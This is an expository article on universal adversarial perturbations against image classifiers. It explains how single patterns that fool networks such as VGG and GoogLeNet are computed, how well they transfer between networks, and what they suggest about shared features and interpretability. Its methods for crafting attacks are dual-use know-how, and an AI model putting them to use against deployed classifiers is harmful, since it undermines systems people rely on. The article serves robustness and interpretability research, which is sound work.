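# Universal adversarial perturbations and what they show about shared features in neural networks

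## What a universal perturbation is, and what it might show

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small, fixed change that makes a machine-learning model err on most of the inputs it is applied to. The best-studied cases involve image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "dog" or "teapot". By 2013 researchers knew they could change a classifier's answer on a particular picture with an alteration too faint for people to notice. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found single patterns that each changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new photographs, depending on the network. Similar effects occur in models that read and write text.

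The finding matters for security because an attacker can prepare such a pattern in advance and add it to any image. It also bears on how neural networks work, because if one pattern changes a network's output on thousands of unrelated photographs, the network may be processing them all through a small number of internal quantities. People who want to understand or control these models would then have much less to study than the millions or billions of numbers inside them. Some steps in this inference are weaker than others.

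### Perturbations and their measures

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, three for each pixel. The list is a vector, which we can picture as a point in the input space, a space with one axis per number. The classifier is a function that assigns a label to every point in that space, and the surface where the label changes is the decision boundary. A perturbation is a second vector, v, that we add to the input x to get a new point, x + v, and the label changes if this move crosses the boundary.

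A big enough change would turn a picture of a dog into a picture of something else, so the definition needs a limit on the size of v. Researchers mostly use two measures. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single entry. A vector that changes 10,000 numbers by 0.03 each has an L-infinity norm of 0.03 but an L2 norm of 3. An L2 limit restricts the overall size of the perturbation, which can be spread over the whole picture or concentrated in a few pixels. An L-infinity limit lets every pixel change at once, but only by a small amount.

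An input-specific perturbation has to be calculated anew for each input, while a universal perturbation is the same for all inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation as a vector v whose norm is at most some limit ξ and for which k(x + v) differs from k(x) with probability at least 1 − δ, where k(x) is the label of a randomly drawn image x. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose label changes. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) use the same term for the share of perturbed images with a wrong label, which is slightly different because a classifier also makes mistakes on clean images.

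An untargeted perturbation succeeds if it changes the label to anything else. A targeted one succeeds only if it produces the output the attacker chose beforehand, and the share of attempts that do this is called the attack success rate. The same perturbation can change the label often but almost never produce the chosen output.

Perturbations also transfer, meaning that they work on new inputs to the same model or on a different model. A pattern might disrupt one network on nearly every photograph but have no effect on another network, while an input-specific perturbation might deceive ten networks but work on only one photograph. Akhtar and colleagues use "transferability" only for success on other models, but many writers use it for both kinds of transfer, which support different conclusions.

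### The linear case

A linear classifier shows how a tiny change can have a large effect on every input. Suppose a model takes an input x of 10,000 values, multiplies each value by a weight, and adds up the products to get a score, w·x, where w is the vector of weights. It answers "yes" if the score is positive. Let each weight be +1 or −1, and let the input values be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of independent terms add, so the score has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100. Very few scores lie more than 300 from zero.

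Suppose we lower every input with weight +1 by 0.03 and raise every input with weight −1 by the same amount. Each input moves by only 3% of its usual spread, but each move lowers the score by 0.03, so together the 10,000 moves lower it by 300. About 99.7% of positive scores are below 300, so they turn negative. Moves of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 3 and changing the sign of around 1% of scores.

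Calculating this perturbation required only the weights, not any input. In a linear model, such a perturbation is automatically universal, because a vector that lowers one input's score by 300 lowers every input's score by 300. But it also moves negative inputs further from the boundary, so it flips the model's prediction for nearly all positive inputs and no negative ones, while the opposite vector does the reverse.

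Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalize this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs, weights of average size m and an L-infinity limit of ε, the best perturbation changes the score by εmn. With ε fixed, this change grows in proportion to n. In the example above, the ordinary spread of the scores grows only with the square root of n, so the change becomes larger relative to the spread as n increases. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the same change of 0.03 per input would shift the score by 3 against a spread of 10 and flip only 24% of the positive cases.

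They also tried it on a real linear model, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. They changed each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (blank paper) to 1 (full ink), in a direction set by the sign of its weight. All the 3s therefore received the same pattern, and all the 7s received its negative. The error rate rose to 99%.

### Why deep networks might behave the same way

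A deep network applies nonlinear operations between its many layers, so the change that most damages one picture could in principle be unrelated to the change that most damages another. Universal perturbations for deep networks therefore came as a surprise.

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that such networks are still close to linear, because engineers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. As evidence, they tracked a network's scores while moving a picture steadily along one adversarial direction. The errors filled long, unbroken stretches of the line. If adversarial examples lay in rare, isolated pockets, the errors would have been scattered points. They concluded that a perturbation's direction matters more than the exact point it reaches, and that perturbations should therefore carry over from one clean picture to another. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural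 Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, credit them with discovering universality on these grounds, before anyone had computed a universal perturbation for a large image classifier.

Explaining transfer across models requires a further assumption, that separately trained networks learn similar functions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial images with a deep network and giving them to two shallow models. When both the deep network and the shallow model made a mistake, a linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, a markedly non-linear model that responds only near points it has learned, did so 54.3% of the time. The gap fits the linear account, though the researchers acknowledged that this account did not explain all the shared mistakes.

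*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but argued for another. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation more directly. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a great number of small regions of input space, but the slope changes from region to region. If the explanation held literally, a picture and its adversarial version would be in the same region. In the paper's tests they were many regions apart, and the adversarial direction crossed more regions than a random direction did. This rules out the strict version of the explanation but not a looser one. A slope can change many times along a path and still point roughly the same way, and a universal perturbation needs only rough agreement between slopes at different pictures.

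### Directions inside a network

Each layer of a network also produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and these lists form a space. If a layer produced only three numbers, each input would correspond to a point in a room. A direction is an arrow in that room, and we can measure how far along the arrow any point lies. Two arrows that don't lie along the same line span a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace. With a third arrow that points out of the plane, they span the whole room. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the same terms apply.

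Singular values measure how a collection of arrows is spread across different directions. Take 100 arrows of length 1 in three-dimensional space. If they all point the same way, the first singular value is 10 and the other two are zero. If they fan out evenly within a flat sheet, two singular values are about 7.1 and the third is zero. If they spread evenly in all three dimensions, all three are about 5.8. When the singular values start high and fall quickly, a few directions account for most of the collection. For a two-class linear classifier, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out, the shortest arrows from each picture to the decision boundary are all parallel, so only one singular value differs from zero.

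Many researchers think models represent features, the properties of the input that they use, as directions in activation space. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), pictures of different cats land near one another because they all lie far along directions for furriness, pointed ears and so on. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a layer may hold far more features than it has neurons if only a few features are active at a time and their directions overlap.

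*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has much support, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. The survey also describes an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers looked for a direction that separated black stones from white ones and got 62% to 75% of squares right. When they looked instead for a direction that separated "my stone" from "your stone", they got 99% right. A feature can therefore seem to have no direction only because the investigator has defined it in the wrong terms.

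### Three claims about what the perturbations show

A single successful perturbation is weak evidence for the low-dimension claim, which is that a behaviour depends on few directions. In the linear example, changing only the first 5,000 inputs, or only the last 5,000, shifts the score by 150 and flips about 87% of the positive cases. These two perturbations don't overlap, so they could be mistaken for evidence of two directions, although the score depends on only one. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a behaviour with many independent weak points can fail when a perturbation exploits just one of them. Better evidence would be many perturbations, or many inputs, whose singular values fall quickly, along with a comparison against random directions of the same length.

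The shared-feature claim is that the same directions or features affect networks' outputs across inputs and across models. A perturbation's success on new inputs supports the claim about inputs. The claim about models is harder to establish, because two networks can make the same mistake for different internal reasons. If a perturbation transfers, both networks are sensitive to it, but researchers would still have to compare what it does inside each. It would also help to know what the pattern contains. Traces of an object the networks have learned to recognise would suggest a different explanation for the transfer than a geometrical weakness would.

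The tractability claim is that models are easier to interpret and control because the other two claims are true. This needs its own evidence, because a direction can be unique and fully known without being intelligible. The model that told 3s from 7s depended on a single direction, the same for every picture, and its designers knew every weight. Yet Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that a person looking at the perturbation would not readily see what it had to do with 3s and 7s. To support the claim, researchers would have to show that knowing the directions lets people predict errors on new inputs or repair one behaviour without harming others.

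### Breaking a behaviour and governing it

Adding a perturbation tests whether a change is sufficient to alter a behaviour. It doesn't establish what the behaviour normally depends on, which is what the low-dimension claim is about. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate the difference with a very small network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The network takes a number x, stores it as the three activations (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the middle activation plus the last one. The output is always x and comes entirely from the last activation, because the first has no connection to the output and the middle one is always zero.

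Suppose the network receives the input 1, which produces the activations (1, 0, 1). An investigator suspects that the direction combining the first and middle activations equally carries the input, and changes the network's position along that direction to the value it would have for the input 5. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the network had received a 5. The investigator might conclude that this direction carries the input, but in normal operation it carries nothing to the output. The intervention changed the output because it used variation in the first activation, which does not affect the output, to change the middle activation, which is normally zero.

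The authors acknowledge that in such a small network the distinction depends partly on the choice of axes, so they also looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The task was to complete sentences about two people with the right name. Changing the activations along one direction in a certain layer cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, while replacing all of that layer's activations in the same way raised it by 8%. The larger cut from changing only one direction suggests that the intervention activated a pathway the model does not usually use.

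A perturbation's effect can also be misleading if the perturbation is unusually large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the vectors that changed the behaviour of two language models had lengths of about 211 and 20, whereas the models' activations ordinarily changed by about 2.7 and 0.8. When the vectors were scaled down to those sizes, their effect was indistinguishable from zero.

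The complementary test is to remove a direction and check whether the behaviour survives. If v is a direction of length 1 and h is an activation vector, adding means replacing h with h + αv for some strength α, and removing means subtracting the part of h that lies along v. In the linear model the two tests agree, because adding enough of the weight direction flips the answer and removing it sets every score to zero. In general, neither result implies the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with two simple circuits. In one, the output needs both A and B, so removing A breaks it, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. In the other, either A or B is enough, so restoring A brings the output back, but removing A alone changes nothing.

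Removal tests understate the importance of components in either-or circuits. Language models contain backup components that compensate when another component fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss. The problem can also arise without backups. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that each of several directions can be sufficient to flip a decision while none is necessary. Suppose a model answers "yes" if the sum of two terms is positive, and each term is +2 for one input and −1 for another. Copying either term from the first input into the second changes the second sum from −2 to +1 and flips the answer. Deleting either term leaves sums of +2 and −1, so neither answer changes.

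In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) treat a direction as a way to control a model if adding it changes the model's behaviour, but they want further evidence before anyone calls it the mechanism behind that behaviour. They checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the experiments justified.

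*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) proposes a criterion for the number of directions that uses both tests. A behaviour has dimension t if control over it improves, or does not get worse, as one adds or removes more directions up to t, and hardly improves after that. An intervention counts as a success only if the model's output remains coherent, since removing enough of a model's activations would stop any behaviour.

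## One image perturbation that fools most ImageNet pictures

Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Alhussein Fawzi, Omar Fawzi and Pascal Frossard released their study of universal perturbations as a preprint in 2016 and published it at a computer-vision conference in 2017. They used six well-known networks that classify pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as "platypus" and "wardrobe".

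### Two conditions and a procedure

The perturbation v had to have a norm of at most ξ and a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried two limits ξ, an L-infinity norm of 10 and an L2 norm of 2,000, with colour values from 0 to 255. An average ImageNet picture has an L-infinity norm of about 250 and an L2 norm of about 50,000, so both limits are about 4% of the picture's norm. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 colour values, changes each by about 5. The perturbed photographs look almost the same as the originals.

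The procedure starts with v at zero and goes through a sample of pictures, X, one at a time. If adding v already changes a picture's label, the procedure moves on. If not, it finds the smallest extra push that would carry the perturbed picture across the decision boundary, and adds that push to v. Whenever v exceeds the limit, the procedure replaces it with the nearest vector within the limit. Under an L2 limit this means shrinking the whole vector, and under an L-infinity limit it means cutting back any entry that is too large. The procedure makes several passes through X and stops once v changes the labels of a large enough share of the sample. Finding the smallest push exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the researchers approximated it.

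This procedure is not guaranteed to work. Suppose v has only two entries, and the network changes its label for one picture once the first entry reaches 1, and for another picture once the second entry reaches 1. After processing both pictures, the procedure reaches (1, 1), whose length is about 1.41. If the limit is 1.5, this vector fools the network on both pictures. If the limit is 1.2, the procedure shrinks the vector to about (0.85, 0.85), which works on neither picture, and no permitted vector works on both. In general, n pictures that need perpendicular pushes of length 1 require a vector of length √n. So if a vector within a tight limit works on thousands of pictures, the pushes they need must have a good deal in common.

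### Fooling rates on new photographs

For the main experiment X contained 10,000 pictures, about ten per class. The researchers then added each finished perturbation to 50,000 pictures that had played no part in computing it, with these fooling rates:

| Network | L2 norm 2,000 | L-infinity norm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
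| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

All six are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. The rates on X were at most 2.4 percentage points higher, so the perturbations had not simply adapted to the pictures in the sample. Extra layers did not clearly protect a network, since the 152-layer ResNet-152 was fooled more often than the 19-layer VGG-19 under both limits. Which network looks most vulnerable also depends on the norm. VGG-16 had the highest fooling rate under the L2 limit and nearly the lowest under the L-infinity limit.

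A fooling rate counts every change of label equally. A change from one breed of terrier to another counts as much as a change from balloon to dog, and a change counts even if the network's original label was wrong.

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) used a different method in *FG-UAP*, with the same L-infinity limit, and reached fooling rates of 98.5% on VGG-16, 97.8% on VGG-19 and 91.5% on GoogLeNet. Robustness therefore does not explain why some pictures kept their labels in 2016, and the 2016 rates are lower bounds on how often one pattern can change a network's answer.

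The small samples needed to compute a perturbation give stronger evidence that inputs share something. With only 500 pictures in X, which left at least half of the 1,000 classes without an example, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures. Ye and colleagues reached fooling rates between 88% and 97% on six networks with only 32 pictures, which they also rotated and flipped, so the 30% reflected the method more than the network. Those 32 pictures can represent at most 32 classes, so the weakness the perturbation exploits in them must also be present in most other pictures.

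### Transfer to other networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested each network's perturbation, computed at an L-infinity norm of 10, on the other five networks. In the table of fooling rates below, each row is the network they computed the perturbation for, and each column is the network they tested it on.

| Computed for | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | CaffeNet | VGG-F | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
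| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 56.5% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 93.3% | 74.0% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 93.7% | 47.4% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 84.0% | 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 45.5% | 78.9% |

On average, a perturbation changed 84% of labels on the network it was computed for and 52% on another network. Transfer was strongest between networks of similar design, at over 70% in both directions between VGG-16 and VGG-19 and between VGG-F and CaffeNet. Transfer also differed by direction, with the VGG-16 perturbation changing 63.4% of VGG-F's labels but the VGG-F perturbation changing only 42.1% of VGG-16's.

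The researchers called such perturbations "doubly universal", but the evidence that they generalize across models is weaker than the evidence that they generalize across images. All six networks are convolutional and learned from the same photographs. When Ye and colleagues applied perturbations made for convolutional networks to vision transformers, which relate patches of a picture to one another instead of sliding filters over it, the fooling rates were only 13% to 32%. Some labels would also change under any noise of this size, and the table gives no baseline for how many.

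A further weakness is that a perturbation can fool a second network without producing the same wrong label. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) computed a targeted perturbation that made VGG-16 classify 83% of pictures as "sea lion". The same perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 41% of pictures, but GoogLeNet labelled only 0.02% as "sea lion". VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, labelled 14% as "sea lion". The two VGG networks evidently share something more specific than a general sensitivity to the pattern, but these figures show no sign that VGG-16 and GoogLeNet do.

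### A few dominant labels

The procedure doesn't constrain the new label, yet the new labels were far from evenly spread. In one example, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added the perturbation to pictures of a balloon, a joystick, a flagpole and some face powder, and the network labelled each one a Labrador or a Chihuahua.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" includes a diagram for GoogLeNet with a point for each class and an arrow from class i to class j if GoogLeNet gave most pictures of class i the label j after perturbation. The diagram consists of separate clusters, and in each cluster most of the arrows lead to a single label. One cluster contains household objects, including "pillow", "refrigerator", "television" and "window shade". Another contains both animals and objects, such as "great grey owl", "leopard", "digital clock" and "space shuttle".

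The researchers suggested that these dominant labels occupy large regions of input space, so a picture pushed out of its own region is likely to land in one of them, but they did not measure the regions. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the perturbation itself contains features the network responds to, and that the picture acts as background noise. On either account, the perturbation does more than push each picture over its nearest boundary, since that would scatter the pictures among many neighbouring labels instead of grouping them under the dominant ones.

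### The subspace of boundary directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for an explanation in the shape of the decision boundary, starting from how badly random noise performs. Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) show in *Mathematics of Data Science* that if both vectors have length 1, their overlap, or inner product, is typically about 1/√k in k dimensions. This is because, if one vector is taken as an axis, the other has k coordinates whose squares add up to 1. Each square averages 1/k, so the coordinate along that axis, which is the inner product, is typically about 1/√k.

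In roughly 150,000 dimensions, the typical overlap between a random direction and the direction to a picture's nearest boundary is 0.0026, so a random vector of length 2,000 moves the picture only about 5 units towards or away from that boundary. According to the study, random noise must have a length of about 20,000 to change a typical label, which implies that the boundary is about 50 units away. On CaffeNet, random vectors of length 2,000 changed 10% of labels, while the optimised perturbation of the same length changed 85%.

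These figures also show that the pushes for different pictures must have a lot in common. If the 10,000 pictures in X had needed perpendicular pushes of 50 units each, a vector of length 2,000 could have provided the required push for at most (2,000/50)², or 1,600, of them. It would also have had no special effect on new pictures. This rough calculation is not from the study and treats the boundaries as flat, but its limit of 16% is far below the observed 85%.

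To examine the boundary directly, the researchers took 50,000 pictures and computed the smallest perturbation that changed each one's label. This perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction, called a normal, shows which way the boundary faces near that picture. They scaled the normals to length 1, put them in a matrix and calculated its singular values, then did the same with 50,000 random vectors of length 1.

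The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the sum of its squared entries, which is 50,000 in both cases, so the two sets of singular values could differ only in how evenly they divided that total. They fell quickly for the normals and slowly for the random vectors. The researchers concluded that most normals lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space, though they did not give its dimension.

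They then tested whether this subspace mattered for pictures that had not contributed to it. They drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the 100 directions with the largest singular values and added it to new pictures. This changed nearly 38% of the labels, almost four times the rate for an unrestricted random vector, though the 100 directions make up less than a thousandth of the input space's dimensions. At least for CaffeNet, this shows that directions that matter for one set of pictures also matter for others, even when combined at random.

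The researchers chose to use 100 directions and report no results for 10 or 1,000, so the experiment does not establish that 100 is the right number. Simpler patterns can also reach 38%. On their conference poster, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare the universal perturbation with five alternatives of equal length, including the average ImageNet picture, a perturbation computed for one randomly chosen picture, and the sum of many input-specific perturbations. The best two alternatives reached 45% and 40%. Some of the alternatives may lie largely in the same subspace, as the sum of input-specific perturbations probably does, but the researchers did not check.

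The researchers attribute the gap between 38% and 85% to the procedure, which finds an especially effective direction instead of a random one. A rough estimate suggests that an effective direction moves most pictures towards their boundaries. In a 100-dimensional subspace, a random vector of length 2,000 typically moves a picture about 200 units along its normal, four times the distance to the boundary, but it is as likely to move the picture away from the boundary as towards it. If every normal lay inside the subspace and every boundary were flat and 50 units away, about 40% of pictures would cross. This is close to the observed 38%, but the assumptions are crude enough that the agreement may be partly luck.

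Under the flat-boundary account, the random vector fails mainly on images that it moves the wrong way, so its length is not what limits it. To reach 85%, the optimised perturbation must point out of the correct region for most images. A low-dimensional set of normals does not by itself guarantee that such a direction exists. In the two-class linear model, all the normals are parallel, yet any one vector works on only one of the two classes. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) calls the flat-boundary account a partial explanation and adds one based on how the boundary curves.

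The researchers also did not test whether CaffeNet could still classify the pictures with the subspace removed. The network could need different directions, or more of them, for ordinary classification.

### How much the perturbations overlap

Reshuffling X changes the order in which the procedure adds its pushes, and so produces a different perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five for GoogLeNet this way. The five looked similar, but after scaling to length 1, no two had an inner product above 0.1, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The researchers took this as a sign that universal perturbations are diverse.

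The formula for random overlaps gives a rough estimate, which is not part of the study, of how many dimensions such perturbations might occupy. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) describes GoogLeNet's input as colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 dimensions. Random vectors in that full space would again typically overlap by 0.0026. Random vectors in a 100-dimensional subspace would overlap by 0.1, and vectors along a single line would overlap completely. A ceiling of 0.1 therefore fits a shared subspace of a hundred or more dimensions, but not a single direction.

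The number of dimensions is probably well above a hundred, because 0.1 is an upper bound on the overlap of all ten pairs rather than a typical value. Ten random pairs would all stay within 0.1 only about 2% of the time in 100 dimensions, and about half the time in 340. The overlaps could also be much smaller than 0.1, so the bound sets no upper limit on the number of dimensions. In their follow-up, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew random perturbations from a single subspace for a network that classifies much smaller pictures, and these also overlapped by less than 0.1. Low overlap is therefore expected even when all the perturbations come from the same subspace.

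The estimate assumes that the procedure picks directions in the subspace more or less at random, which may not be true. The perturbations might instead all share one component, with remainders unrelated to each other. With an overlap of 0.1, the shared component could be √0.1, or about 32%, of each perturbation's length. In a perturbation of length 2,000, it would be about 630 units long, over twelve times the typical distance to the boundary in CaffeNet. If distances in GoogLeNet are similar, one shared direction could account for much of the fooling even though the perturbations look almost perpendicular.

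*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) raises the more basic objection that an inner product between pixels may not be a suitable way to compare perturbations. It argues that perturbations computed in different ways probably have very similar content. For example, if one picture is blank except for a bright dot, and a copy has the dot moved one pixel to the right, their inner product is zero even though both contain the same thing.

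Universal perturbations should keep working when they are shifted, for a reason given in the paper. A shifted photograph is still an ordinary photograph, so the perturbation should work on it too. Shifting the perturbed photograph back returns the photograph to its original position and displaces the perturbation. Since a convolutional network gives much the same answer wherever things are in the picture, the displaced perturbation should also change the label. One pattern can therefore produce a whole family of perturbations with little pixel overlap, so a hundred dimensions of input space need not mean a hundred different features.

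### Training on perturbed pictures

If a network's weakness depended on only a few directions, training it on examples of the perturbations might remove the weakness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on VGG-F. They computed ten universal perturbations, then trained the network for five more passes through the training pictures, adding one of the ten to each picture with probability one half. They kept each perturbation's direction fixed but scaled it for each picture to the smallest strength that changed the label.

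They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network. Its fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7% for the original network, though the retrained network made slightly more errors on clean pictures. No later round of retraining brought the fooling rate below 76.2%. It was 80.0% after a second round with ten new perturbations and, according to the researchers' poster, 79% after a third.

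The researchers argue that universal perturbations are too diverse for this treatment to work, so a network that has learned to resist some directions remains vulnerable along others. The overlap estimate is consistent with this explanation. Ten perturbations span at most ten dimensions, and three rounds of ten span at most thirty, which would leave most of a subspace of several hundred dimensions uncovered.

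The result is poor evidence for any particular number of directions, though, because the training was brief and used each perturbation only at the minimum effective strength. A network could pass that test by moving its boundaries slightly further from the training pictures, without losing its sensitivity to the direction. The experiment does count against a simple form of the tractability claim. The researchers knew which patterns disturbed VGG-F and could produce as many as they liked. After three rounds of training against them, one new pattern still changed the network's answer on more than three quarters of pictures.

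## How many directions a classifier is sensitive to

The decision-boundary normals that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected for CaffeNet lay mostly in a small subspace of input space, so one vector may disturb many pictures at once. This does not explain why the vector pushes so few pictures deeper into their own regions. Several groups have since proposed reasons why pictures share sensitive directions, but they differ on how many such directions there can be. A study from March 2026 found that the images a network assigns to one class spread over thousands of dimensions, which at first seems to contradict the idea that only a few directions matter.

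### Flat boundaries and curved ones

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved two theorems in 2017, one for boundaries that are flat near each picture and one for boundaries that curve. In both, they assumed for simplicity that every picture is the same distance from its nearest boundary, and they used that distance as the unit of length.

The flat theorem assumes that the part of each unit normal inside some m-dimensional subspace has a length of at least 1 − ξ. Then some vector v, at most √(em)/(δ(1 − ξ)) times as long as the typical distance to the boundary, changes the labels of at least 1 − δ of the pictures, if we can add v to some pictures and subtract it from others. In CaffeNet, the universal perturbation was about 40 times as long as this distance. With m = 100 and ξ = 0, the theorem guarantees that some vector of that relative length changes the labels of at least 59% of pictures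 when it is either added or subtracted.

However, a universal perturbation has only one sign, and the guarantee weakens as m grows. For a linear classifier with L classes, m is at most L − 1. The researchers note that in deep networks m is usually larger than the number of classes, so the flat theorem's bound is too loose to explain how vulnerable these networks are.

The sign of the vector stops mattering if the boundary curves around the picture. Suppose again that a picture is 1 unit from its nearest boundary. If the boundary is flat, a move at right angles to the shortest way out never crosses it. But if the boundary curves so that the picture's region lies inside a circle of radius 50 that touches the nearest boundary point, the same move leaves the region after at most √(2 × 50 − 1), or about 9.9 units, whether it goes left or right. If the boundaries near many pictures curve like this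 along the same direction, one vector can move all of them out of their regions.

The curvature theorem makes this precise. It requires a subspace S of m dimensions in which most directions are curved for almost every picture x. If we draw a random direction v from S and look at the plane that contains both v and the shortest way out from x, the boundary in that plane must, with probability at least 1 − β, bend towards the picture by at least a fixed amount κ. The bend must also continue far enough from the picture. Then some vector in S changes the labels of at least 1 − δ − β of the pictures, and its length is at most

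√(2 log(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ.

The circle of radius 50 corresponds to κ = 0.01. With δ = 0.1, the second term is 10, close to the 9.9 units above. The first term is needed because a random vector in S is not exactly sideways and may point slightly away from the nearest boundary. This component shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, so the first term falls from about 24 at m = 100 to about 8 at m = 1,000.

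Under the flat theorem, universal perturbations need normals that share a small subspace. The curvature theorem places no condition on the normals, and its bound improves as the number of curved directions increases. A network with thousands of shared curved directions would therefore be easier to fool with one vector than a network with only a few. If curvature is the right explanation, the success of a universal perturbation is not by itself evidence for the low-dimension claim, so researchers have to measure how many directions are curved.

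Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. They estimated the boundary's curvature near 100 training pictures and took the directions with the largest average curvature. On 1,000 new pictures, the boundary also curved towards the picture along these directions, as long as the subspace was small. Random vectors from the subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of new pictures, at one fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool it on most of them. This was about as good as the 2016 procedure, which needed at least 2,000 pictures. Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled the network less often.

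Cross-sections of the decision boundary also show that shared curved directions are rare in LeNet and CaffeNet. The boundaries of these networks were almost flat along random directions but curved strongly along perturbations from the 2016 procedure, although that procedure does not look for curvature. The theorem would apply equally well if shared curved directions were common.

### The changes that a layer amplifies most

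A different explanation treats a network as approximately linear for small input changes. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) look for the input change that most disturbs one of the network's hidden layers. If f(x) is the list of activations at that layer, its Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each input value. A small perturbation v changes the activations by approximately J(x)v.

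To find one v for many pictures, Khrulkov and Oseledets maximise the total size of J(x)v over a batch, with the L-infinity norm of v fixed. This is equivalent to stacking the pictures' Jacobians into one tall matrix and finding the input that the matrix amplifies most. If we measure both input and output by ordinary length, that input is the matrix's first singular vector. They use a generalised version, with the L-infinity norm for the input and, for the output, a norm that gives most weight to the largest changes.

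For 64 pictures and an early layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix would take about 30 terabytes, so they use the power method, which only needs the products of the matrix with vectors. The ordinary power method starts from any vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescales the result and repeats. For example, if a matrix triples the first of two entries and leaves the second alone, one round turns (1, 1) into (9, 1) and the next gives (81, 1), ignoring the rescaling. The vector soon points almost entirely along the first entry, which is the direction the matrix amplifies most.

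The best perturbations computed from 64 pictures, with the same L-infinity limit of 10 as in 2016, had fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50, measured on 50,000 pictures. Sixteen pictures were enough for 56% on VGG-19. The 2016 procedure reached only about 20% when Khrulkov and Oseledets ran it on 128 pictures. If a layer amplifies a direction for a few pictures, it therefore probably amplifies that direction for most others, which supports the part of the shared-feature claim that concerns inputs.

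Strongly amplifying a perturbation at one layer evidently does not guarantee that the label will change. In VGG-19, a layer with a singular value of 785 gave the 60% fooling rate, while a later layer with a value of 3,064 gave 52% and one with 1,275 gave only 33%. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that singular values do track vulnerability across whole networks, because those of ResNet50 are much smaller than those of the VGG networks. The pattern is less clear between the two VGG networks, since VGG-16 has the larger singular value at all four layers they list for both, yet its highest fooling rate is lower.

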